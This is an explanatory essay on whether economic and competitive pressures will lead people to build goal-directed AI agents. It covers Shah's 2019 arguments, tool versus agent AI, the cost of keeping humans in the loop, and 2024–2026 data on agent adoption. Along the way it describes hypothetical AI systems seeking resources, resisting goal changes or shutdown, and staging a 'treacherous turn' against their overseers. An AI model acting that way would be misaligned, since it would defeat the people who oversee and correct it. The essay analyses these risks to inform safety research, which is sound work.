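# Will humans build goal-directed AI agents? The economic and competitive pressures

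## Shah's question and the arguments he weighs

AI safety researchers informally call an AI system goal-directed if one can predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation by working out which behaviour would best achieve some goal. A chess engine that searches for winning moves is goal-directed, unlike a pocket calculator. Goal-directedness matters for safety because almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources, keep running and resist changes to the goal. Researchers call these convergent instrumental subgoals. A system with a slightly wrong goal and the ability to plan over years might pursue them against the people who built it.

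Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, took up the separate question of whether anyone will build goal-directed systems in an online essay on 5 January 2019. Much of the writing he had read on AI risk assumed that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, would have goals because rationality required it. Shah reasoned that if intelligent systems must have goals as a matter of mathematics, safety depends on getting the goal right. But people could choose another design if machines will have goals only because people build them that way, provided somebody finds a design that does the same work.

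The prediction that people will build AI "agents" can mean three things, and each needs separate evidence. People may build systems that act, for example by running code or placing orders, instead of only giving advice. Those systems may also pursue the tasks they are given and find their own way around obstacles. And they may pursue long-term goals of their own that extend beyond any single task and have no set time limit. Most of the AI agents that companies sell today are LLM agents, which are large language models that use software tools in a loop to carry out a task. They clearly act, but that doesn't show how far they pursue tasks or goals of their own.

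### Why mathematics does not settle it

Coherence arguments are theorems showing that if nobody can exploit an agent's choices, for instance through a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with but less money, then it must choose as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes). In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (December 2018), Shah answered that any behaviour meets this condition. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Then even a robot that only twitches maximises U, though nobody would say it has a goal.

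Katja Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence does push advanced AI towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is much weaker than a proof that advanced AI will be goal-directed, and it leaves open what people will decide to build.

### Minimax players, lookup tables and imitators

Shah's definition of goal-directedness is based on an example from *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an earlier essay in the same series. Two programs play noughts and crosses. One reads the board and the rules and runs the minimax algorithm, which works through the possible continuations, assumes the opponent will always reply as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically until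 someone reverses the rule for winning, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program reads the new rule and still plays perfectly, while the table program keeps making the moves that suited the old rule and loses to almost anybody.

The original game does not distinguish the two programs, so Shah's definition requires some goal from which one can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances. He admitted that he did not know how to draw the line in theory between what counts as a goal and what doesn't. "Human well-being" should count, but not "follow this exact table" or "choose actions that begin with the letter A", or the twitching robot would qualify as goal-directed. He also left the pursuit of power out of the definition. He thought an agent that optimises for something over the long term would probably seek power and resources, but as a consequence of having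 the goal.

Readers of the January essay applied the definition to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, and the result shows that being goal-directed in this sense has little to do with skill. AlphaGo Zero combines neural networks, which suggest moves and estimate who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The program counts as goal-directed when the search is running, but the networks alone do not, even though they still beat an ordinary player.

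Shah separated this from an older debate about tool AI and agent AI, to which Gwern Branwen's case for agents belongs. A tool AI only gives information or advice for a human to act on, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Shah thought that a system could act without being goal-directed, and gave the example of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the behaviour of a demonstrator such as a human. A program that copies a human driver is an agent because it turns the wheel itself, but it need not be searching for actions that get the car to its destination.

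Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, found the example unconvincing. If the demonstrator has a goal, the imitator seemingly has to carry out the same sort of computation as the demonstrator to predict what it would do in a novel situation, which makes the imitator goal-directed too. An imitator that cannot generalise in this way looks more like a tool than an agent.

Shah had two answers. The first was that humans are only partly goal-directed, so an AI that faithfully imitated them would be too, and he thought this was sufficient by itself. The second, which he offered as an intuition, was about an AI that takes its goals from someone else. If Shah pursues X, his AI assistant pursues X, and if he switches to Y, so does the assistant. He suggested that the assistant's real goal was "whatever goal Rohin has" rather than X, and that it would lack some of the convergent instrumental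 subgoals of a system whose goal was simply X. He allowed that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property he cared about.

This answer works for a design that people might build, but much less well for an ordinary trained network. A commenter called ESRogs pointed out that a network which learned from demonstrations of X, and then stopped learning, would probably carry on with X after its human had moved to Y. Shah agreed, but he had in mind a system that keeps learning from its human and stays uncertain about what the human wants. Such a system would take an unfamiliar kind of resource only when confident that the human would, and otherwise watch or ask. Shah wrote that a system trained by imitation learning as engineers practised it in 2019 might acquire the new resource, leave it alone or burn it.

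In the comments under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a reader asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal. In one reply, phrased as a change of mind, a commenter stopped describing systems that pursue other agents' goals as "not goal-directed" but still considered the distinction important. Shah took a middle position in a discussion under his next essay, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). He wrote that an agent that optimises a known, definite utility function is clearly goal-directed, and that a system that maximises no simple function is clearly not. He placed agents that optimise a function they are unsure of and learn about from humans between these two, and he counted imitation learning among the unclear cases.

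### Five reasons to expect goals

The simplest argument for goal-directed AI is economic. People want powerful AI in order to achieve their goals, so it seems natural that they would build AI that has goals. Shah replied that this argument requires the human and the machine together to be goal-directed, but not the machine alone. He acknowledged that if the machine is much more intelligent than the person, the person does best to delegate nearly every decision, and the machine could then look mostly goal-directed. Yet even a small human share of the work can make a difference over long periods. Shah imagined an AI that receives an instruction each day and plans and acts only for that day. It could be extremely powerful without any long-term goal, though he thought very powerful optimisation over even a single day was probably unsafe. His other example was a corrigible agent, one disposed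 to accept correction, redirection and shutdown by its operators, but he warned that "corrigible" and "goal-directed" are both so fuzzy that the answer may depend on how they are defined.

The day-planner is goal-directed by the noughts-and-crosses test, because if it meets a new obstacle at noon, that morning's instruction is the best predictor of what it does next. But its goal doesn't last beyond the day. In his reply, Shah therefore concedes that people will want systems that pursue tasks, and disputes only the further step to long-term goals.

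Goals also help machines do better than people. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, searched for a way to win and found a move, the 37th, that human experts had not thought of. Shah called this a good argument, since goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways for AI to outperform humans. He did not rebut it, but suggested where to look for alternatives. Besides the day-planner and the corrigible agent, these included learning how humans reason and running that reasoning for longer than any human could, and building systems that stay uncertain about the goal and ask for clarification when its possible interpretations would lead to very different actions. It is unclear whether human-style reasoning, however long it ran, would have found move 37.

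Shah gave the most space to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. It was his best guess in 2019 for the method that would take AI past human performance. The mathematics of RL describes an agent that chooses its actions to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. That sounds very like a search for the best action according to a measure of goodness. And because the sum runs over the rest of time, it sounds long-term as well. Discounting shortens the view somewhat, but Shah regarded it as largely a device to keep the sums finite and the learning stable, and declined to rest any reassurance on it.

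He doubted that trained systems match the formula. RL agents of the time learned to repeat behaviour that had worked well in the past, and they typically failed outside the conditions of their training. This did not look to him like a search for the best action. It also made a much-discussed danger unlikely for such agents, the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its overseers. An agent that only repeats past successes would not attempt a treacherous turn, because one has never happened before.

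A commenter asked what stopped researchers from using RL to train agents that search over actions. The reply was that they had tried something close to it, model-based RL, in which the system learns a model of the world and uses it to compare possible sequences of actions. With plenty of data and computing power, this did worse in practice than methods without a model. One suggested explanation was that the learned model predicts well only in situations the system has already encountered, so the search produces either something familiar or nonsense.

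Shah's next doubt concerned the time over which an RL agent collects reward. Training runs in episodes, each a bounded attempt at a task, and the agent adds up its reward within one episode. He concluded that one should expect the agent to be goal-directed only over the current episode. A reply in the discussion explained that training would select against an agent that spent its whole episode making money to use later, because it would earn no reward.

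Some tasks have very long episodes. Shah's example was the job of a CEO. The ordinary deep RL approach (RL with large neural networks) would be to write a reward function for how good a CEO the system is, let it try many ways of being a CEO, and have it learn from the results. But each try is a full episode of running a company, and collecting enough of them would take an extremely long time. Training on fragments of the job might avoid this problem if the system could generalise from them to the whole. Shah thought that position was tenable but did not expect the approach to work. He concluded that a CEO system would probably have to come from a method other than ordinary deep RL, and that this method might not be goal-directed. He said he would not be surprised if people found such a method, and he was not predicting slow progress.

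Two of these doubts, that agents merely replay old successes and that nobody can gather enough experience of long tasks, were about the technology of 2019, and better technology could refute them. The point about episodes would hold even for a far more capable system, as long as training rewards nothing beyond the episode. Shah later gave plain deep RL a better chance of producing very powerful AI, though he still did not think it clear that it would. His higher estimate moved him towards expecting such AI to be goal-directed. He appears to have kept the point about short horizons. Robert Wiblin, summarising a more recent interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Shah's natural prediction is that models will learn to grab short-term reward, without the ambitious long-horizon goals that power-seeking requires.

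Another argument is that humans, and perhaps some animals, are the only known generally intelligent agents, and they seem quite goal-directed. Shah answered that this is a correlation with a sample size of one. Counting intelligent animals such as octopuses, whose evolutionary history and nervous systems differ greatly from ours, might enlarge the sample a little. But all of them evolved, and AI developers can use methods other than evolution, which he described as a rather stupid blind search over a large space. The argument made him warier of creating AI by evolutionary search but did little to convince him that every good AI system must have goals.

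The last of the five arguments is that goals make an AI easier to predict, which Shah calls interpretability. He could predict that Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess without being able to predict Carlsen's moves. Similarly, people who know an AI's goal can predict something about where it will end up, even in novel circumstances. Shah did not see the intent behind this argument. If goal-directed behaviour tends towards catastrophe, it is odd to recommend it because it makes the catastrophe easier to foresee. He also expected engineers to know much more about a system they had built than that it seeks some goal, which is about the simplest model of a system. The argument is weak as a forecast too, because it assumes developers would choose a design for this kind of predictability.

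### His conclusion and the designs he proposed instead

Shah concluded that people would "by default" develop goal-directed AI. In the end he relied on only two considerations: the things people want from AI are easy to phrase as goals, and the stated aim of RL is to build goal-directed agents, even if the agents of 2019 did not look goal-directed. Because people can depart from a default, he urged researchers to look for ways of getting the same capabilities without giving the AI a utility function to optimise, whether hand-written or learned.

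Two days later, in the essay on safety without goal-directed behaviour, Shah named three candidates. One is a goal-conditioned policy with common sense. A person gives the system a goal in ordinary language, and the system interprets it as a sensible listener would. Its common sense also keeps it from blocking a new goal, even though accepting one means abandoning the current goal, because people would not want it to interfere. Shah thought a system might learn to behave this way by inferring human norms, which are probably much easier to learn than human values.

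Corrigible AI is another candidate, and Shah deferred to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's account of it. The remaining proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, replaces a single agent with many bounded services that together solve hard problems. One service might work for an hour to produce a plan for some goal. Another would take the plan, work on the next step for an hour and leave instructions for the step after that. Each could be goal-directed within its hour, but none would optimise over the long term.

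Each of these can be redescribed as pursuing one goal. The common-sense system, for instance, could be optimising for "following orders without doing anything people would reliably judge as crazy". Shah did not want those versions, because they bring back the worry that a slightly wrong goal means disaster. He hoped for systems whose good behaviour is inherent in how they reason, with no separate goal to get slightly wrong. He claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule such systems out, not that he knew how to build them.

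Wei Dai, replying under the same essay, was about as pessimistic about these designs as about goal-directed ones. He argued that goal-directed agents at least have a body of theory, which might one day let researchers reason rigorously about their safety, whereas a theory of corrigibility would have to start from scratch and might not be possible. He added that the alternatives rely on a person to approve or carry out each step, so they inherit human failings such as openness to manipulation. Shah agreed that confusion about what non-goal-directed agents are is the biggest drawback of trying to build them. He was still more hopeful than Wei Dai, because he expected that an adequate solution without formal theory would very likely be good enough. AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed Shah later in 2019, similarly noted his faith in AI researchers to fix problems as they come up. Wei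 Dai also worried that competition might push the alternatives into approximating goal-directed agents whatever their designers intended, and Shah conceded that this counted significantly against his view.

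## Why agents might outcompete tools

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The proposal to build tools instead of agents came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he declined to recommend the institute, a charity concerned with making future AI safe, partly because it seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because it isn't designed to maximise any overall quantity.

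Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given existing data D. A tool then explains the result to a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well, while an agent carries out A. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the next step can always have the software explain the result instead of acting on it, and Karnofsky thought this separation was possible with nearly all the software of the time. He expected a very capable AI used as a tool to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

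A tool can be goal-directed in Shah's sense without acting, and he thought a system could also act without being goal-directed. If a road closes, the best way to predict what Google Maps will display is to work out which remaining route is quickest, so a tool can contain a search for the best action. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom worried that a powerful enough search inside a tool might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt. Requiring a person to approve the plan would protect against this only if that person understood it.

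Some people had already told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that such developers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that security measures were the way to stop them. He also once thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that getting to know the field had changed his mind about whether the experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned.

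### The human as the slow step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that ordinary customers will ask for agents because advice is rarely what they ultimately want, so agents can emerge without reckless developers. A driver wants to arrive without having to drive, and a trader has little use for excellent stock advice that is good for only a few microseconds.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a human in the loop can hold back a fast machine. Suppose a person takes a fraction h of the time that a task requires and the AI takes the rest. If the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

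$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

With s = 10, the task goes about 1.8 times faster if h = 0.5 and about 5.3 times faster if h = 0.1. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/h, which is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision would limit the algorithm to at most twice its speed.

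The incentive to remove the person from a task grows as the AI improves. If the human step takes a tenth of the total time at the start, removing it saves only a tenth. Once the AI is ten times faster, the same step takes 53% of the total time, and once it is a hundred times faster, 92%.

But Amdahl's law applies only to steps that have to happen in sequence. A company can hire several reviewers to work in parallel, or check a sample of decisions afterwards so that no decision has to wait for a person. A trading firm that competes over fractions of a second can't insert a reviewer before each trade, but an insurer that takes a week to settle a claim probably has time for a person to review it first.

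People can also add errors. Gwern's clearest example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and contributed by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human's job shrank largely to preparing openings. In chess it is unusually easy to see when the human has become a burden, because every game has a clear result and players can compare teams over many games.

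A simple break-even rule, which is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Gwern, shows when a human check pays for itself. A company should keep a check that costs c as long as

$$p \times q \times L > c,$$

where p is the chance that the AI makes an error, q is the share of errors that the person catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. Suppose a check costs $5, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $500. If the AI errs 5% of the time, the check saves $20 on average and is worth keeping. If the error rate falls to 1%, it saves $4 and the company does better without it. Now suppose that an error costs $1 million. Even if the AI errs only once in 10,000 cases, the check saves $80, and it remains worthwhile until errors become rarer than one in 160,000.

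The reviewer's skill matters too. Gwern points out that people who oversee a good machine lose the ability to correct it, like drivers who follow their satnav without thinking. In the $500 example with a 5% error rate, a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors saves $5, which is no more than the check costs. A company also counts only the losses it bears itself. If it would pay 1% of a $1 million loss and strangers would pay the rest, the check that saves society $80 saves the company 80 cents, so the company has a reason to drop it.

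The rule leaves out mistakes that the reviewer introduces. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of economic theory, describe a model by Zhong that includes them. Each decision-maker in a chain may correct an error or add a new one. When there are two options and the right one is known but may be carried out incorrectly, the best arrangement puts whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors last. Hadfield and Koh think that humans probably belong in that position today, but they don't think this is inevitable. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than AI combined with humans.

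Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The break-even rule supports a similar conclusion. As error rates fall, companies first remove people from routine decisions where mistakes cost little. They keep people involved where mistakes could cause large losses, if they are held accountable for those losses.

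### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's other reply is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can also choose how to learn. In active learning, for example, a system picks which examples get labelled. Suppose a factory accepts every rod longer than some unknown cut-off between 0 and 100 centimetres, and a learner has to find the cut-off to within one centimetre. If it receives random rods labelled "accept" or "reject", only about one in a hundred will fall within any given centimetre around the cut-off, so it needs on the order of 100 labels. A learner that picks its own rods can start with one of 50 centimetres. That label rules out half the range, the next rod halves what is left, and seven labels narrow the range to less than a centimetre.

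The random method needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, while the halving method needs about log(1/ε). For an error of 0.01%, that is roughly 10,000 labels versus 14. The gain is this large only in a toy problem with a single quantity to find and no incorrect labels.

Karnofsky anticipated part of this argument and suggested that a tool could report what data would help it and why, leaving people to collect it, or could gather more data itself using a fixed list of safe actions. A factory worker could easily handle seven requests, but a learner that needs millions of answers would soon be waiting for people again. Much of the practical force of the argument about learning therefore comes from the argument about speed.

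Tools have a harder time when they need data that nobody would think to collect. As Gwern explains, a record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because gripping takes a long sequence of precise movements. A robot that tries its best guess, learns from the result and tries again can learn to grip. Similarly, Go programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the records used them. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional strength to beyond any human by playing against itself.

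Agents may also improve by generating training data as they work. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which this data makes the next round of work cheaper, which favours firms that already use many agents. Tools can benefit from a similar loop. Google collects traffic data from drivers who use Google Maps and tracks whether they keep using the app. Gwern thinks this makes Maps a "secret agent", since Google tests changes on users to raise user traffic and advertising revenue. That description fits the company, its experiments and the software together better than it fits the part that calculates a route.

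### What the superset proof shows

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to do anything except communicate, and it then works as a tool. So every possible tool is also a possible agent. If T is the set of tools, A the larger set of agents, and V(x) measures how well system x performs, then

$$\max_{x \in A} V(x) \ge \max_{x \in T} V(x).$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Engineers have to find a good system by training, and a larger set of possibilities can make that harder. Gwern states some of the conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Gwern also acknowledges that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computing power to train. An agent that has learned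 not to act still differs from a system that can't act, at least for a user who has to decide whether to trust it.

The proof also doesn't address long-term goals, and many of the "actions" in the essay don't involve them. One of these actions is attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than others. Others include deciding how long to compute, which examples to train on and how large a change to make after each one. A chatbot that only answers questions uses attention throughout, and it is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A program that picks the most informative rod to measure has a goal, but only until it finds the cut-off.

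YouTube's recommendation system offers stronger evidence for goal-directedness. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by REINFORCE, an RL method that takes account of a recommendation's later effects. Gwern quotes the project's lead author, who called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and spoke of leading users "toward a different state". YouTube gained by optimising an outcome over time instead of predicting the next video. Overall, Gwern's evidence is stronger for the forecast that people will build systems that act than for the forecast that these systems will be goal-directed in Shah's sense. It offers little reason to expect goals that outlast a task.

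### When rivals set the pace

A company or an army that would prefer to keep people involved may have to remove them if its rivals do. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, made this point in the discussion under Shah's January essay. He wrote that the US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop", where a person orders each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. Some missile-defense systems already gave operators only seconds to accept or override a plan.

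Sotala drew on a list of military incentives from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Air combat may require decisions faster than the human nervous system can make them, which is the Amdahl argument again. Remotely piloted drones need communication links that an enemy can jam, and a submarine that must stay silent before battle can't transmit a request for permission. Pilots are expensive, and long, boring shifts lead to accidents. A faster reviewer would not solve these other problems. Gwern adds that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

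In business, Sotala pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Even after this loss, firms continued to trust algorithms with enormous sums. He expected the fear of such losses to restrain start-ups less than established companies, because start-ups have less to lose. If the start-ups succeeded, they could force established companies to follow. Both of his cases show a strong incentive to let machines act, but neither requires long-term goals. An interceptor that fires within a second does not need to plan far ahead.

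Wei Dai came closer to an argument for goals. In his reply to *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he wrote that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", whereas the designers of any alternative have to achieve both efficiency and safety. Shah answered that having some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient, so the alternatives would have a lower standard to meet if everyone who mattered understood this. He granted that people might build dangerous systems anyway, because they underestimated the risk or felt they had to keep up in a race, but he was hopeful about convincing them.

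Shah's answer depends on persuasion, and Karnofsky, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to doubt that it will work. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that some AI developers don't believe in the risks and others may accept them, rejecting the idea that they all want to slow down but feel trapped. Persuasion also faces the problem from the break-even example, which is that a catastrophe would harm everybody, but a developer weighs only its own share of the harm against its profits.

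In a comment on the January essay, Wei Dai gave another reason, which leads more directly to long-term goals. A group of people could cooperate through an agent built to represent a combination of their values, if they could all verify that it did. Others might then have to hand over control to similar agents to remain competitive, unless they found an equally efficient way to cooperate. He also thought that people might use an AI with fixed goals to protect their values against manipulation or gradual corruption. But cooperating through an agent requires people to verify its goals, and Hadfield and Koh stress that current training methods leave an AI's goals opaque.

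Competition could also shape which goals people give their agents. Hadfield and Koh consider bargaining, where a person often does better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal. Employers may be able to choose an AI negotiator's preferences more freely than a human's. If both sides pick ever tougher agents, they may lose deals that would have benefited both. Hadfield and Koh present this as a possibility for economists to study. The agents would need to be stubborn only until the negotiation ends.

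### Doubts about how far the pressure goes

Eric Drexler, whose Comprehensive AI Services model Shah named among his alternatives, disputes that competition favours general-purpose agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he treats agents as one class of product that AI development can supply, and he sees little competitive incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI. He argues that humans can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop, so they need not become the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. He acknowledges that applications which act in the world raise different concerns, and that competition may favour AI systems whose advice is appealing for the wrong reasons.

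Drexler's position is compatible with much of Gwern's. A service that drives a car or writes software takes actions, and it may pursue its task hard. They disagree about whether anyone gains by combining such services into one system with lasting goals. Gwern's examples of speed show an advantage only in removing people from individual steps, not in letting a machine decide which business to be in.

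The computer scientist Boaz Barak questioned the argument about intelligence. He agreed in 2023 that people would build useful agents, and he did not insist on keeping humans in every loop. But he thought it would be hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data, because a model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He compared a language model such as GPT-4 to a forklift, with the model doing the hard intellectual work. In his illustrative example, 99.9% of the computing power behind a stock-trading agent would go into the predictive model, and a small amount of further training and instructions would make it an agent.

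This is a good objection to the claim that a system must act to become intelligent, though the 99.9% would fall if developers spent more on RL. But it is a weak reason to expect tools to outcompete agents, because if the extra layer is thin, it is also easy to add. A reader replied to Barak that people can easily turn a predictive model into an agent and that competition pushes them to do so.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepted that economic forces favour some goal-directedness, since it saves people from working out the strategy themselves, but doubted that they favour very much of it. Her spectrum has a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She placed "weak pseudo-agents" between them, which make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to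 achieve it. For example, a house-cleaning robot might run on a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It would tidy the house reliably but have no tendency to start pursuing tidiness more consistently.

Grace argued that if strong goal-directedness often produces results that users dislike, they will pay for less of it. She noted that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. The market would then settle on a level of agency that gets most of the work done without too many side effects. She expected this level to be higher than is best for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the users.

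In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, regardless of how it works internally. They agree that a car can drive from one place to another without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity has so far failed to achieve must, almost by definition, find new ways to do so, and many of these involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition makes objectives harder to achieve. For example, if one party uses AI to place election advertisements, the other party's AI has to win against an opponent that already has such help.

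They concede that people will probably not deploy systems they know will turn out badly. They worry that the problems may be invisible, or that safety methods may work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly. A reader objected that bringing about an objective "reliably" already implies control, and that cars have become both more powerful and safer because customers want power they can direct.

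Jenner and Treutlein have the stronger argument on hard tasks, where a fixed set of rules is unlikely to be enough and customers will pay for systems that work out their own approach. Such systems are goal-directed in Shah's sense. But a difficult objective can still have an end. A system that searches for a drug against one disease may need great ingenuity but no goal beyond finding a drug that works, so demand for solutions to hard problems doesn't by itself create demand for goals without a time limit.

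## What companies sold and customers used, 2024–2026

### From answers to actions

The chatbots that companies sold in 2023 and most of 2024 were close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Coding agents followed in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February, and OpenAI made a limited first release of Codex in April. These programs can read a project's files, edit them, run the result and try again if it fails. By early 2026 Anthropic also had Cowork, an agent for general office work, and customers were using Codex to draft documents and analyse data.

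Developers describe these products as systems that pursue goals. In *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI in science, Google DeepMind defines an agent as a language model "given a goal and the tools to pursue it". Unlike a chatbot, it can plan, split the plan into steps and correct its own errors. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani reports that by mid-2026 both Claude Code and Codex had a goal mode and could run in the background or on a schedule. In the most automated arrangement he describes, a coordinating program turns a backlog of tasks into continuous work, and a person steps in only when something fails. Such a system might run for months and still have no long-term goal, because each of its goals comes from the backlog and ends with the task, as in Drexler's model of bounded services.

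### What agents can change

An LLM agent can do only what its software tools allow, so *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studies agents through the tools that developers publish for them. Most large developers support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from November 2024 for connecting models to other programs. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools built to this standard and had a language model sort them by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

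Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and from 21% to 71% of downloads of tools from registered companies. Action tools make up only 36% of the tools in the collection, so their share of downloads reflects what people choose to install more than what is available. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

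Downloads are a rough measure of use, because someone may install a tool and then call it thousands of times or never. Stein found download records for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages that contain the tools, and the method credits each download to every tool in the package. If a browser package holds twenty action tools and five perception tools, one download adds twenty to the action count and five to the perception count, so a few popular packages can shift the total. Software and IT packages account for 90% of downloads, and Stein suspects the figures mostly show what developers are trying out.

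A change this large is still good evidence that people want systems that act, but much weaker evidence about goals. Stein explains that tools determine which actions an agent can take, while its independence and the complexity of the goals it can pursue depend on the underlying model and how people set it up. Stein also cites a survey of people who deploy agents, in which 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

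Most of the action tools support work of medium importance, such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception. The number of public packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### Who hands over work

OpenAI can observe both how many people install Codex and how they use it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The paper also compared three groups of people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, and measured how much of each group's output came from Codex. It counted output in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

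| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because the people who adopt Codex use it heavily. Among individuals, fewer than 1% of users generate about a sixth of all the text. The two products also overlap. In one week of June, 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT involved at least one outside tool, such as a web search, while 40% of exchanges with Codex involved none.

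Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, treat the company's staff as a preview of adoption when there are few obstacles, because the staff know the models well and face no limits on use. In January 2026 OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. But management also promoted its use, in a company-wide effort that included training sessions, and OpenAI has its own reasons to want employees to use an agent it sells. The 17.3% among business accounts is a better guide to what other employers want so far, although OpenAI's customers are probably keener on AI than the average firm.

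People are also handing over larger pieces of work. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person an estimated eight hours or more, and by May 2026 the share was 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the text of requests by a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. The estimates cover what users asked for, whether or not Codex finished the job. Nobody can spell out every step of a day's work in one message, so the agent has to find most of the steps itself.

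Some users run several agents at once. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at the same time, while about two-thirds of users elsewhere never had more than one. Running agents in parallel partly avoids the human bottleneck in Gwern's argument, because the others can keep working while one waits for a person to answer.

### How far people leave the loop

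Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tested more directly whether people stop supervising agents. It measured the length of Claude Code's turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes in autumn 2025. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The rise was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to it along with better models. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them.

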